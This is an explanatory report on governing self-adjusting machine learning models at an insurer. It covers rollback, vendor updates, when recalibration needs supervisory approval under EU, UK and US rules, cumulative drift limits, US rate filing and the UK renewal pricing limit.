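To roll back to an earlier version of a model, the insurer must have saved more than its parameters. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends treating the model, its data processing and everything else it depends on as one unit. If the new claims predictor takes car values in thousands of euros and the old one takes them in euros, restoring the old predictor without its data processing would produce badly wrong prices. *ChequeMark* proposes recording the model version with every prediction, so that staff can trace a disputed price to the version that produced it.

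Software can roll back a model within seconds of a breach, but it should not immediately retrain the model on the same data. The procedure of Sadeghian and colleagues blocks retraining after a rollback caused by corrupted data until 200 consecutive cases look clean or a time limit expires. After a rollback caused by poor performance, the pause is shorter and can end early if the restored model gets much worse.

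Rollback did not guarantee a better result. On a stream with subtle data corruption, the procedure did worse than continued retraining, even though in 22 of 30 runs it rolled back the model after the corruption began. This was partly because its new models learned from fewer labelled cases.

Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't reverse the decisions the newer version made. If 3,000 customers have already bought policies at the wrong price, people must decide whether to offer refunds and whether to leave those sales out of later training data.

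The previous version is sometimes no safer than the new one, as in the sepsis experiment, where both failed on corrupted records. The insurer then needs a fallback, such as a short formula with a few stable inputs. Such a formula can be accurate. On one of the three datasets that Côté and Côté used, a traditional insurance formula predicted claim frequency as well as a much more complex model. The fallback should avoid the data feeds most likely to fail, and staff should test it regularly, since a formula that nobody has updated for five years may misprice every policy. For the fraud detector, the fallback could be fixed referral rules plus a random sample of claims.

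### When a vendor updates the model

These controls are all harder to apply when an outside vendor runs the model, because the vendor may change it without telling the insurer. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the gate in the credit experiment offers no protection here, because the model can change while the firm's own instructions stay the same. The suggested precautions are to lock the model version and its settings, record what connected tools return, and regularly send the model the same test questions.

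Suppose the motor insurer buys a score for each car's repair costs. It could submit the same 1,000 cars every night and compare the scores with the previous night's. If the test cars are a random sample, the insurer will almost certainly notice an update that affects 1% of cars, but it has only about a 63% chance of noticing one that affects 0.1%. If the model gives varying answers to the same question, staff need to repeat the tests to distinguish an update from ordinary variation.

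A vendor's data can change even if its model doesn't. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing. This adds a credit enquiry to each record, so a model that counts enquiries may rate every customer as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

An insurer that uses a vendor's model can have the contract require the vendor to announce updates, supply test results and keep the old version available while the insurer decides whether to approve the new one. The insurer can then compare both versions on its own customers' data. An update that improves average accuracy across all the vendor's clients may still make predictions worse for a firm that mainly insures young drivers. If the vendor withdraws the old version, the insurer can't roll back, so it needs a fallback that it can run itself.

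## When does recalibration turn an approved model into a new one?

Most updates can go live once they have passed the firm's own tests and staff review. A few models also need a supervisor's permission, mainly the internal models that some banks and insurers use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital is the money that absorbs losses before they reach customers. It is expensive to hold, so a firm gains when its model produces a lower figure. Supervisors therefore approve these models before use and restrict later changes.

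The motor insurer's three models need no approval of this kind, although some supervisors require insurers to file their prices. But suppose the insurer also has an approved internal model that puts its capital requirement at €200 million and uses the claims predictor's forecasts as an input. Each monthly recalibration of the predictor then changes the capital figure. After enough recalibrations, the insurer could be running a model that its supervisor never approved.

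### Maintenance or model change?

Banks use market risk models to estimate losses from movements in market prices. An EU regulation describes maintenance of these models as aligning them with their current data, correcting errors and making minor adjustments, all strictly within the methods, processes and systems that the supervisor has already approved. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, repeats this description in its guide to internal models (ECB, 2026). By that standard, the motor insurer's recalibration is maintenance as long as the algorithm only finds new values for factors in the approved formula.

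Machine learning makes it harder to distinguish recalibration from a model change. In its 2021 consultation with the Bundesbank, BaFin acknowledged that firms and supervisors were already arguing about this distinction for traditional models. It gave examples of model changes for machine learning but no general definition.

| Alteration | BaFin's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating how risk factors such as interest rates are likely to move, in a model of losses from trading partners' defaults | Generally maintenance | The link between inputs and outputs keeps its form |
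| Retraining a neural network | Possibly a model change | The structure can change, including the number of layers |
| Adding a risk factor | Model change | The model draws on new information |
| Using machine learning for a task for the first time | Can count as a model change | The firm's method has changed |

Retraining a neural network is the difficult case, because many different sets of parameters can fit the same data almost equally well. BaFin warned that even if markets had barely moved, a retrained network might differ so much from the old one that supervisors would have to treat it as a model change. Suppose the old network relied mainly on the age of each car and the new one relies mainly on where the customer lives. If older cars are concentrated in certain regions, both networks could produce a capital requirement of €200 million. Their estimates would diverge once the insurer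 started selling in a new region, but comparing the two totals beforehand would not reveal this risk.

Insurers had a version of this problem before they had neural networks. BaFin points out that insurance groups' internal models already include formulas that algorithms partly build. An insurer needs to know how its capital would change under thousands of combinations of market and claims shocks, and calculating each one in full takes too long, so it fits an approximate formula, often a polynomial. An algorithm adds and removes terms, keeps those that improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity, and refits the result. This year's formula might contain a term for interest rates combined with claims inflation that last year's did not. It seems more sensible to ask whether the supervisor approved the procedure that picks the terms than to treat every new term as a model change, which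 could require the insurer to get permission each time it ran the procedure.

Under BaFin's proposal, supervisors would assess a firm's maintenance methods and its policy for classifying later changes when they first approve the model. They would also need to follow routine maintenance closely enough to notice when many small changes were altering the original model.

### Which version should validators check?

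BaFin left open which version validators should examine when a model is frequently retrained, though it wanted validation to be continuous, not just annual. The ECB has since given a partial answer, expecting validators to test how much a machine learning model's results depend on the chosen hyperparameters and on randomness in training.

The motor insurer could retrain its model ten times on the same data. If the capital figures ranged from €197 million to €203 million, the validators would know that chance alone can move the result by about 1.5% in either direction. They could then judge the update procedure and the spread of versions it produces, as well as the version in use. The ECB also considers it best practice for a bank's systems to track model versions, so that the bank can replicate and verify the decisions its models produced.

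BaFin's demand that firms justify frequent updates also covers risk models that need no approval. For these, the firm has to weigh up-to-date data against its ability to explain and validate the model. The ECB likewise expects banks to justify any dynamic machine learning model they use to calculate capital requirements. In most cases, it also expects their internal auditors to examine highly complex or dynamic models in depth every year, so frequent updating brings extra work.

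Monthly recalibration may be hard to justify for a capital model. Solvency II, the EU's main insurance law, sets the capital requirement to cover losses in all but the worst year in 200, and one more month of ordinary claims adds very little information about a year that bad.

### What the industry wanted

Banks, insurers and their associations largely accepted the existing rules but wanted a narrow definition of "model change". In the replies that BaFin published in 2022, several respondents argued that training should not count as a model change, even if it also adjusts the hyperparameters. They saw it as part of the regular recalibration that firms already carry out.

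One respondent would count a model as new only when the learning process itself changes, and would treat the search across modelling approaches as part of that process. This works well for a formula with ten factors, because recalibration can't change its form. It works badly for a process that can choose between a simple formula and a neural network, because a supervisor who approved that process would be approving almost anything it might produce.

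Other respondents attached conditions, such as requiring a new calibration to meet set quality standards or the firm to be able to explain any large jump in the output. One suggested looking at changes in the weight of each type of information instead of the list of inputs, since swapping one input for a very similar one may change little. That proposal fits BaFin's worry about retraining rather well, because a model can keep every input and still use them in an entirely different way, which comparing only the lists of inputs would miss.

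Insurers told BaFin that they did not expect to retrain machine learning risk models more often than traditional ones, though they thought fraud detection might need more frequent retraining. This makes the most extreme case, a capital model that learns continuously, look unlikely in insurance. But the replies are weak evidence of what firms do now. Few capital models used machine learning at the time, so most respondents were predicting what they would do. Firms also have an interest in needing fewer approvals, and BaFin published only a summary and selected anonymous quotations, without saying how many respondents held each view.

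### How small changes add up

Suppose the insurer and its supervisor agree that any update that moves the capital figure by more than 5% is a model change. Each monthly recalibration then raises the figure by 1.5%. No single update comes near the limit, but after a year the figure has grown by a factor of

1.015¹² = 1.196

or 19.6%, from €200 million to €239 million. Twelve monthly falls of 1.5% would take it down by 16.6%, to €167 million, and the supervisor would have approved none of them.

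As with the caps on single factors, the insurer needs to measure each update against the last approved version. The rises would then pass the limit in the fourth month, when they total 6.1%. The insurer also has to be strict about when that baseline changes. If the baseline resets every January without a review, the model can keep changing by 4.9% a year, which compounds to 27% over five years.

The capital figure can change because the business has changed as well as because the model has, so comparing the figures from before and after the updates doesn't isolate the model change. Suppose the figure has risen from €200 million to €239 million, but the approved version, run on today's customers, gives €220 million. Growth in the business then explains €20 million of the increase and the updates explain €19 million, which is a model change of 8.6% relative to the €220 million. To make this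 comparison, the insurer has to keep a working copy of the approved version and run it on current data.

Random error alone can also push a model past a cumulative limit. Suppose each update starts from the previous version and adds a random error, typically 1.5% up or down. The errors partly cancel out, but after twelve months the typical distance from the approved version is 1.5% × √12, or about 5.2%. The insurer would have roughly a one in three chance of ending the year outside the 5% limit, even if nothing outside the model had changed. Retraining from scratch each month avoids this build-up, because each version then estimates the same target without inheriting the previous version's error.

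Some updates change individual predictions without changing the total. Suppose half of the insurer's 100,000 customers have a predicted cost of €320 each and the other half €480. Over a year of updates, the two halves gradually swap predictions. Every customer's prediction has then changed by €160, but total predicted costs have stayed at €40 million throughout, so a limit on the total would not detect the change. Detecting it requires a check on how the model ranks customers. The insurer still needs the limit on the total as well, because an intercept shift can change the total by any amount without changing the ranking.

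### The European rules

Under Solvency II, the insurer writes a policy for changing the model, and the supervisor approves it together with the model itself. The policy separates major changes from minor ones. Major changes need approval in advance, as do changes to the policy. The insurer can make minor changes without prior approval if it follows the policy, but a combination of minor changes can count as a major one. Whether the motor insurer's twelve rises count as a major change therefore depends largely on the baseline set in its policy. If the policy combined only changes made in the same quarter, all twelve rises could go ahead without prior approval, because three of them add up to just 4.6%.

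The ECB's guide covers banks and is more specific about automatic updates. The ECB generally expects a bank to classify the first switch from a largely traditional model to a mostly machine learning one as a material change, which gets the closest supervisory attention. After that, the bank should monitor whether recalibrations and autonomous adaptations significantly change how the model ranks borrowers or distributes loans across its grades. Such a change counts as material even if the total capital figure hardly moves. The bank should also watch for material changes that have been split into smaller ones, which EU rules forbid.

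For dynamic models, the ECB also expects a bank's monitoring to show when small automatic changes have added up to a material one. Software must not implement a material change on its own, or any smaller change that the bank has to report beforehand. The motor insurer could build the same rule into its update gate, so that the fourth rise in the earlier example would wait for a person to approve it.

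The ECB's machine learning expectations apply only to complex models with many parameters and limited explainability, and they expressly exclude logistic regression. A bank that recalibrated a logistic regression every night would not have to meet them, but the general ban on splitting material changes would still apply. The EU's AI Act has a separate test, called substantial modification, for high-risk AI systems.

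European bank supervisors have meanwhile been making model changes easier. A document from the Council of the EU (2026) describes new standards from the European Banking Authority (EBA) for models of credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay. The standards rely more on numerical thresholds and shorten the list of changes that automatically count as material. Full redevelopments and new estimates of core risk parameters stay on the list. According to *The EBA Streamlines Supervisory Approvals for IRB Model Changes*, a summary by the consultancy iason, ongoing data updates are not assessed for materiality.

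If a bank's self-adjusting model recalculates the probability of default from new data every month, the bank could call the result an ongoing data update, while a supervisor could call it a new estimate of a core risk parameter. The bank's change policy has to settle which it is before the first automatic update. The ECB expects such policies to contain clear criteria for when a change to the machine learning counts as a change to the model.

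In March, the ECB (2026) also announced that, subject to safeguards, it would assess changes to credit risk models after banks introduce them rather than before. Banks will no longer have to maintain an old and a new model in parallel while they wait for a decision. *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes*, by another consultancy, ADVISORI, gives 1 October 2026 as the starting date and describes the new route as one for standard material changes.

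The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority relies on broader principles. Its 2023 supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, addresses dynamic recalibration, in which a model's parameters adjust automatically while it is in use. The statement gives no percentage at which a recalibrated model becomes a new one, so each bank has to set limits that suit the model's risk and defend them to its supervisor. It applies to banks with permission to use internal models for capital, including their models for other purposes, but not to insurers.

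### US guidance without enforceable standards

US bank regulators leave even more to the firm. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the main US guidance on model risk since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The three regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

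SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor model risk management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. The guidance covers how banks manage models in general, so it isn't a direct counterpart to the European procedures for approving changes to capital models.

SR 26-2 mentions recalibration mainly as a remedy. When a model's results stray too far from what the bank expected, the bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. How often validators return depends partly on how often and how much the model changes, but SR 26-2 doesn't specify when a recalibrated version needs its own validation. If monthly updates each raised a model's output by 1.5%, the bank could reasonably call in its validators after the fourth update or wait for the next scheduled review.

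The guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent and the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations and sets suitable controls, such as limits on its use. A bank whose model has a new version every month could end up relying on this exception all the time.

SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine learning models but not generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators consider both too new and too fast-moving. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the regulators would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of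 it by early December.

In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on its own by giving its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its current term for AI. It described the framework as more applicable to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to how fast a system changes and how much it relies on continuously updated models. They may also reassess a system after a material change. The framework creates no enforceable requirements either, so banks must still decide for themselves when an updated system needs a fresh review.

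### Delayed corrections or gradual drift?

Strict thresholds can keep a firm on a model known to be out of date. Suppose the motor insurer's costs really are rising, so each monthly increase of 1.5% is correct, and the 5% limit is measured from the approved version. The first three updates take the capital requirement to €209 million. The fourth would take it to €212 million, which is over the limit, so the insurer applies for approval. Under Solvency II, the supervisor has up to six months to decide on a complete application. If it takes all six and the insurer releases no further updates in the meantime, the correct figure will have reached €232 million by then. The requirement will be €23 million too low, and switching to the newly approved version will still leave it €20 million too low.

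Loose thresholds cause harm when the updates are wrong. Suppose late-reported claims make each recent month look less costly than it was, and the capital requirement falls by 1.5% a month. If the insurer compares each version only with the previous one, the requirement drops from the correct €200 million to €167 million within a year. The lower requirement also frees capital for other uses, so the insurer's managers have little reason to look for the mistake.

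There is better evidence that delays do harm than that models drift away from their approved form. BaFin's warning about drift was a forecast, made when few capital models used machine learning. The Council's document reports that a sustained load of applications for material changes had strained supervisors' resources and held up banks' repairs and improvements to their models. But those delays arose mostly with traditional models, which people change one decision at a time. A self-adjusting model can produce far more changes without anyone proposing them, so the case for looser rules applies to it only in part.

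The insurer could reduce both problems by treating increases and decreases in its capital requirement differently. It could put any update that raises the requirement into effect at once and report it afterwards, but wait for approval before making decreases beyond the cumulative limit. In the first example, the requirement would have kept pace with rising costs. In the second, the updates would have stopped after the third month, with the requirement at €191 million. A mistaken increase would cost the insurer's owners money, but it wouldn't leave policyholders less protected. Changes to the ranking would still need a separate check, since they can leave the total unchanged.

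Reviewing changes afterwards, as the ECB now plans to do, also shortens the delay, but it suits a model that changes once every year or two better than one that changes every month. If a supervisor starts examining a March update in September, the model will have gone through six more updates by then. If the supervisor rejected the March version, the insurer would have to decide what to do with the later ones, especially where each had started from the one before. It could do so only if it had saved every version and kept the approved one running on current data. That would bring back some of the parallel running that the ECB's reform was meant to end, although a copy kept only for comparison needs much less work than a second official model.

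## What do insurance supervisors expect, and where do self-adjusting models strain the rules?

The motor insurer's everyday models don't need the approval that capital models do, but supervisors still regulate how the insurer sets prices, accepts customers and handles claims. Many US states review prices before or soon after insurers start charging them, and the UK limits what insurers can charge customers who renew. The EU authority (EIOPA) and the international supervisors' association (IAIS) concentrate on how an insurer manages its models.

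Machine learning is common in insurance. In 2022, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators, surveyed 193 car insurers and found that 88% were using, planning to use or exploring AI or machine learning. In its next two surveys, the share was 70% for home insurers and 58% for life insurers. In Europe, EIOPA reported in 2024 that half of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers were already using AI.

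These figures don't show how many models adjust themselves. Fully autonomous decisions were rare in the Bank of England's survey, and insurers often wait a year or more to update their pricing models. An insurer that recalibrates its renewal pricing model monthly probably does so more often than most of its competitors, and its supervisor may have seen few models like it.

### Who answers for a model that keeps changing?

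The IAIS advice on shifting responsibility and independent overseers is harder to follow when development never really ends. If validators set the pass marks for the update gate, they help choose every later version of the model. The insurer could have the pricing team propose the pass marks, the validators challenge them, and internal audit check how the gate works in practice.

The IAIS also wants managers to be open about how a reinforcement learning system balances short-term against long-term rewards, but it doesn't specify who should be told or in how much detail. Telling a supervisor that the renewal pricing system's reward counts three years of profit would reveal little, since a one-year reward led to the same price rise. The supervisor would learn more from the discount factor, the number of years and the prices the system chooses for a few typical customers.

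For systems that can change how they make decisions by themselves, the IAIS suggests keeping event logs and a record of every modification, which supervisors and auditors should be able to see. For the claims predictor, that means saving 12 versions a year. If the pricing system learned from each of 100,000 renewals, it could go through 100,000 versions, but the insurer wouldn't have to store them all. The insurer could save one version a day, plus every outcome the system learned from, in order, and any random numbers it used. To reproduce a disputed price, staff would start from that day's saved version and replay up to about 270 updates.

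The IAIS advises insurers that buy systems from outside to consider whether they need a kill switch, a backup system, or mechanical controls on the model's inputs and outputs. A mechanical control can be as simple as software that blocks any premium outside a fixed range, and it works even if nobody understands the latest version of the model.

The IAIS recommends regular retraining and validation to deal with drift, even though it counts a model's adaptability as a risk. These positions are compatible as long as validation keeps up, but the advice doesn't limit how often a model may update, so a model could update faster than anyone can validate it. In its *Resolution of comments for the consultation on the draft Application Paper* (2025), the IAIS explained that it added only a limited amount of the material respondents suggested, partly to keep the paper concise.

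### Europe's approach: controls in proportion to harm

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) applies only to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The Opinion therefore excludes systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, which the Act classes as high-risk, but it does cover the motor insurer's models.

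An insurer first assesses how much a system could affect customers and the business, then chooses controls in proportion. The criteria include how many customers the system affects, how far it can act on its own, and whether the law requires people to buy the insurance, as with motor insurance.

This assessment can become outdated even if the insurer installs nothing new. Suppose the fraud detector's alerts are spread evenly across customers when the insurer assesses it, but a later refit directs many of them at people who had accidents abroad. EIOPA expects insurers to review their approach regularly, particularly when the number, type or importance of their AI systems changes. An insurer that checked only its list of systems would find the same detector and might not reassess it, so a shift in who gets the alerts should also trigger a review.

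EIOPA expects insurers to set out in writing the roles and escalation procedures for human oversight throughout a system's life. The board is responsible for the overall use of AI, compliance and audit staff check that it is lawful, and the actuarial function controls the systems within its remit. The claims predictor fits that remit fairly well, but the fraud detector may not, so the insurer has to decide who reviews its refits. The insurer can outsource some oversight tasks but remains responsible for them.

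The documentation should make a model reproducible and its history traceable. EIOPA's illustrative examples include the code of every model in use, the reasons for choosing an algorithm, and the timing of reviews and retraining. For high-impact uses, they also include the training data, the hyperparameters and the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the random parts of training. Without the seed, an insurer might be unable to reproduce a neural network's original prices. If keeping all this is too burdensome, the insurer can make the model auditable in other ways.

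EIOPA also expects insurers to monitor performance closely enough to find and correct drift promptly. It wants systems to perform consistently throughout their life, which can require changing them. For example, a locked claims predictor could fall short if repair costs rose and nobody updated it.

Whether a model counts as AI under the AI Act depends more on the method it uses than on whether it changes. EIOPA cites European Commission guidelines under which well-established methods such as logistic regression can fall outside the Act's definition. A logistic regression that recalibrates every night might therefore not count as AI, while a locked neural network would. The Actuarial Association of Europe supports excluding other traditional methods too (AAE, 2025). Insurance law requires proportionate governance of any mathematical model, whether or not it is AI, so the label matters less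 than it seems.

### Can oversight make up for a model nobody can explain?

EIOPA accepts that human oversight can compensate for weak explainability, within limits. Its main examples are systems that process images, video or text, where a full explanation may be impossible and there may be no suitable alternative. In those cases, an insurer can add stronger safeguards, better control of the data or more human oversight. The IAIS takes a similar view, but suggests considering a simpler model if the risks are high.

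Suppose the motor insurer uses a neural network to estimate repair costs from photographs. Nobody can fully explain why it estimates €1,800 for a dented door, but an engineer can inspect the car, and the garage will later send a bill. If retraining makes the network worse, staff can find out by checking a sample of claims.

An insurance price is much harder to check. Nobody can tell by examining a young driver whether the expected cost is €600 or €640, and one year without an accident is almost no evidence either way. People who oversee an unexplained pricing model have to judge it from thousands of customers' claims, often months later. Oversight is therefore a much weaker substitute for explanation in pricing than in the first case.

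Simple formulas are also usually a suitable alternative for pricing. Both EIOPA and the IAIS suggest that insurers could use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. The motor insurer could retrain a neural network every night, without directly changing anyone's price, and compare its predictions with the claims predictor's. If the network kept estimating costs for electric cars 15% higher, an actuary could investigate and perhaps adjust the formula.

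### What does a US state approve?

Each US state regulates insurance prices separately, but state laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer files a rating plan, which contains the base prices, factors and rules for calculating a customer's premium. The model is part of the evidence for that plan.

NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models White Paper* (2020) explains that insurers often use a model to suggest rating factors, then choose the factors they will charge. If the claims predictor suggests a factor of 1.5 for young drivers and the insurer chooses 1.55, the regulator can ask why. The white paper gives states guidance without changing their laws. It concentrates on generalized linear models, which are relatively transparent formulas that include logistic regression, and warns that neural networks will be harder for regulators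 to understand.

An automatic refit may need a new filing, depending on what it changes and on state law. If the claims predictor recalibrates but the filed factors stay the same, no customer's price changes, so the insurer normally has no new rate to file. But if the insurer wants to charge young drivers 1.5 times the base price instead of 1.6, it is changing its rates and must follow the state's filing law. The white paper groups these laws into several types.

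| Type of state law | When the insurer can usually charge the new factor |
|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the state approves it |
| File and use | After filing it, sometimes following a waiting period |
| Use and file | At once, with a filing soon afterwards |
| Flex rating | Without prior approval, if the change stays within a set band |
| No file | At once, though the rate must still meet the legal standard |

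The difficult case is a rating plan that uses the model's output directly. If the plan assigns customers to price bands by score, a refit could move thousands of them into different bands without changing the filed price manual. The NAIC expects insurers to document major changes to a model and share them with regulators in good time. It advises regulators to find out whether a model is periodically refreshed and to check that a previously approved component is the same version as the one under review. An insurer that treated such a refit as routine maintenance would therefore take a considerable risk.

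A premium can also change automatically without any refit, because the customer's details change. Customers get older, and insurers usually update driving records and credit information at renewal. When a driver turns 25, for example, the young-driver factor no longer applies under the same filed rule.

### Monthly refits meet slower reviews

When an insurer replaces a model, the NAIC suggests that supervisors ask why the new version is better, which inputs the insurer has added or dropped, and how renewal premiums would change, including the largest increases. This review is manageable once a year, but if the motor insurer filed every month in ten prior-approval states, it would make 120 filings a year.

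The reviews would also delay the insurer's price changes. If a state takes 30 days to decide, an insurer that files its April recalibration at the start of May would get approval at the start of June, when the May version is ready. Customers would always pay prices at least one version behind, and any objections from the regulator would add to the delay.

States can ask NAIC staff for technical help reviewing models. The June 2025 text of the *Model Review Manual*, NAIC (2025), limits each state to two initial model reviews a month, so an insurer that filed a newly fitted model every month could use half of its state's allowance. Reviews generally cover only the 20 largest insurance groups and outside vendors licensed or operating in at least ten states. The staff don't recommend whether a state should accept a model. The NAIC plans separate requirements for the information insurers submit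 to support a refresh of a model they have already filed, which could make repeat reviews quicker.

A practical compromise would be for the insurer to let the claims predictor recalibrate monthly in the background, but file new factors once or twice a year. The insurer would lose some accuracy between filings, but its actuaries would have time to distinguish lasting changes from the effects of a bad winter.

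Filing rules can also interfere with measures meant to protect customers. Suppose a driver's expected costs justify raising the premium from €500 to €600, but the insurer caps the rise at 10%. The driver pays €550, while an identical new customer pays €600. The NAIC warns that some states may consider such limits unfairly discriminatory if they substantially weaken the link between premiums and expected costs.

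Rollback has a similar problem because, once a new rating plan has replaced the old one, the insurer may need another filing to charge the old rates again. It should check this before relying on rollback, and also check that any fixed price table it keeps for emergencies is lawful to use in that state.

Random renewal prices would be hardest to defend. The NAIC advises regulators to determine whether each characteristic in a model relates to differences in expected losses or expenses, and a random number clearly doesn't. Charging customers more because they are reluctant to switch insurers is hard to defend for the same reason, even if a reinforcement learning system identifies it as very profitable.

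### A new US examination tool

State regulators are also testing a way to examine insurers' AI outside individual price filings, which could cover the fraud detector as well as pricing models. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues report in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* that the trial was due to run from March to September 2026. The results are meant to inform reviews of how insurers treat customers and of how they manage financial risk.

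The law firm Bressler reported in *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026) that states participating in the pilot had generally approached insurers based in their own state, and that regulators met weekly to discuss it. Foley, another law firm, advised insurers in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* to treat a request as an early examination that could affect later scrutiny.

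Regulators were still revising the tool as the pilot began. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records that the responsible working group discussed further edits in February. *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month*, by the software vendor Monitaur, reported that the tool had become the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement and that the group would refine it in September and October. Examiners will need to ask how often a self-adjusting model updates and who releases each version, since a description written on the day of the request could be out of date within a month.

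### The UK's limit on renewal prices

Since January 2022, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has barred home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new customer through the same sales channel. The charity Citizens Advice had complained to the competition authority in 2018 that loyal customers were paying more in several markets. The FCA later found that 6 million home and motor policyholders would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018 if they had paid the average price for their risk.

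The problem extends beyond the UK. The IAIS notes that several supervisors have seen profit margins that are often much higher for loyal customers than for newer ones. EIOPA refers insurers to its 2023 statement on pricing practices it considers unfair to customers.

The UK rule applies to the price, however the insurer arrived at it. Suppose the motor insurer sold in the UK, and one of its customers paid the equivalent of €480 last year and would pay €500 as a new customer. The renewal pricing system normally chooses among €432, €456, €480, €504 and €528. The rule excludes the last two because they exceed €500. However often the system retrains, it cannot charge this customer extra for loyalty, even if a badly chosen reward makes that look profitable.

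Self-adjustment complicates compliance because the new-customer price depends partly on the claims predictor. If a recalibration raises that price to €510, a renewal at €504 becomes lawful. If it lowers the price to €470, even a renewal at last year's €480 is too high. The insurer should calculate both prices from the same version of the predictor and save them together, so that staff can later show that the offer complied.

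Price experiments must also respect the limit, so the system can't give a renewing customer a random price above what the same person would pay as a new customer. If it tests only lower prices, it will learn little about how customers respond to increases. The insurer could instead apply the same random adjustment to a customer's new-customer and renewal prices, but identical customers would still pay different amounts.

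A system that controlled both prices could also comply with the renewal rule by raising the price for new customers, which would let it charge existing ones more. Suppose 90,000 renewing customers each pay an extra €20 and none of them leaves because of it, so the insurer gains €1.8 million. If it loses half of its 10,000 expected new customers and each is worth €310, it loses €1.55 million and is still €250,000 better off. Competition may make the real loss larger, but the renewal rule alone would not prevent this strategy. The rule also does not stop an insurer from charging higher margins to people who rarely shop around, provided new customers of the same kind pay them too. Other FCA rules on fair value may still apply.

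### Applying the rules to the three models

The same monthly or weekly update creates different problems for each of the motor insurer's models.

| Model | Main rule at stake | Where self-adjustment causes trouble | A possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims predictor | US price filing | Monthly updates can outpace reviews | Recalibrate in the background and file new factors less often |
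| Fraud detector | Fair and transparent claims handling | A refit can direct suspicion at a different group | Compare alert rates after every refit and reassess the detector if they shift |
| Renewal pricing system | The UK renewal limit, and the US link between prices and costs | The limit moves with the claims predictor, and random prices treat equal risks differently | Check every offer against the limit and experiment only where the law allows it |

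The claims predictor can also affect who gets insurance. Suppose the insurer declines applicants with a predicted claim risk above 25%. If recalibration raises the intercept by 0.245, as in the earlier example, an applicant's predicted risk can rise from 21% to just over 25%, and the insurer declines the application even though nobody has changed the underwriting rule. An actuary who reviews the update should therefore see how many people cross the cut-off, as well as how much the average prediction changes.

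Declining someone is especially serious in motor insurance because people need cover to drive legally. The IAIS's criteria for judging risk include whether cover is legally required and how easily an insurer can reverse a decision. If an updated model declines an applicant who would have qualified under the previous version, the insurer could refer the case to an underwriter. That would slow the effect of the update, but it would catch errors before they left people without cover.

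The IAIS wants customers to be able to challenge a claims decision, correct the data behind it and ask for human intervention. It accepts that insurers may have to withhold details of how they detect fraud. In one of its sample explanations, the insurer tells a customer that a claim needed checking because its timing and nature matched certain patterns. The explanation is easy to understand but gives an honest customer very little to dispute.

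The fraud detector's alerts are even harder to explain usefully, because it flags claims for being far from its twelve groups. The investigator should judge the evidence for each claim without treating the alert as proof of fraud. If a customer complains, someone should also check whether the claim would still trigger an alert once the relevant data are corrected. This check needs the version of the detector that flagged the claim, because a later refit may have moved the groups.

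### Flexible principles or firmer limits?

Insurers generally want supervisors to set broad principles and adjust their demands to the risk. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA) argues in *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025) that overly prescriptive guidance could quickly become obsolete and deprive the industry of AI's benefits. US insurers have also resisted the new examination tool. Hilton reported in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (2025) that the tool would need more drafts, and in *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* (2026) that regulators were still addressing the industry's feedback in February.

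The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) also supports proportionate rules, but it wants supervisors to consider how a system affects customers, including their access to insurance, as well as the insurer's scale and complexity. By that standard, a small insurer could keep simpler records than a large one but would still need strong controls on a model that decides whom to insure.

Insurers and regulators have also disagreed about what an insurer must prove about its rating factors. NAMIC's *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* presents US mutual insurers' objections to the draft of the NAIC's white paper. They said the draft would require insurers to show why a factor causes losses and would impose a disparate impact standard, which looks at whether a factor disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. They argued that regulators had no legal basis for imposing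 such requirements through a white paper. The adopted version lists causation and disparate impact among the topics for possible future guidance, but it still suggests asking insurers for a rational explanation of how each factor relates to cost.

The Center for Economic Justice, a US consumer group, wants firmer requirements. It has argued that regulators should make insurers test their results for unfair discrimination and that descriptions of governance are not enough. *Actuaries at Play* (Hennosy, 2022), a column in an insurance trade magazine, dismisses the white paper as help for reviewers who want to appear to understand what they are about to "rubber stamp".

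That opinion is harsh, since the document contains dozens of detailed questions, but the reviews do have gaps. The NAIC acknowledges that many state insurance departments have no actuaries of their own or have limited money to hire outside help. NAIC staff can examine a model for them, but its procedures exclude separate analysis of disparate impact or correlation with unlawful characteristics, so a state that wants this analysis has to do it itself.

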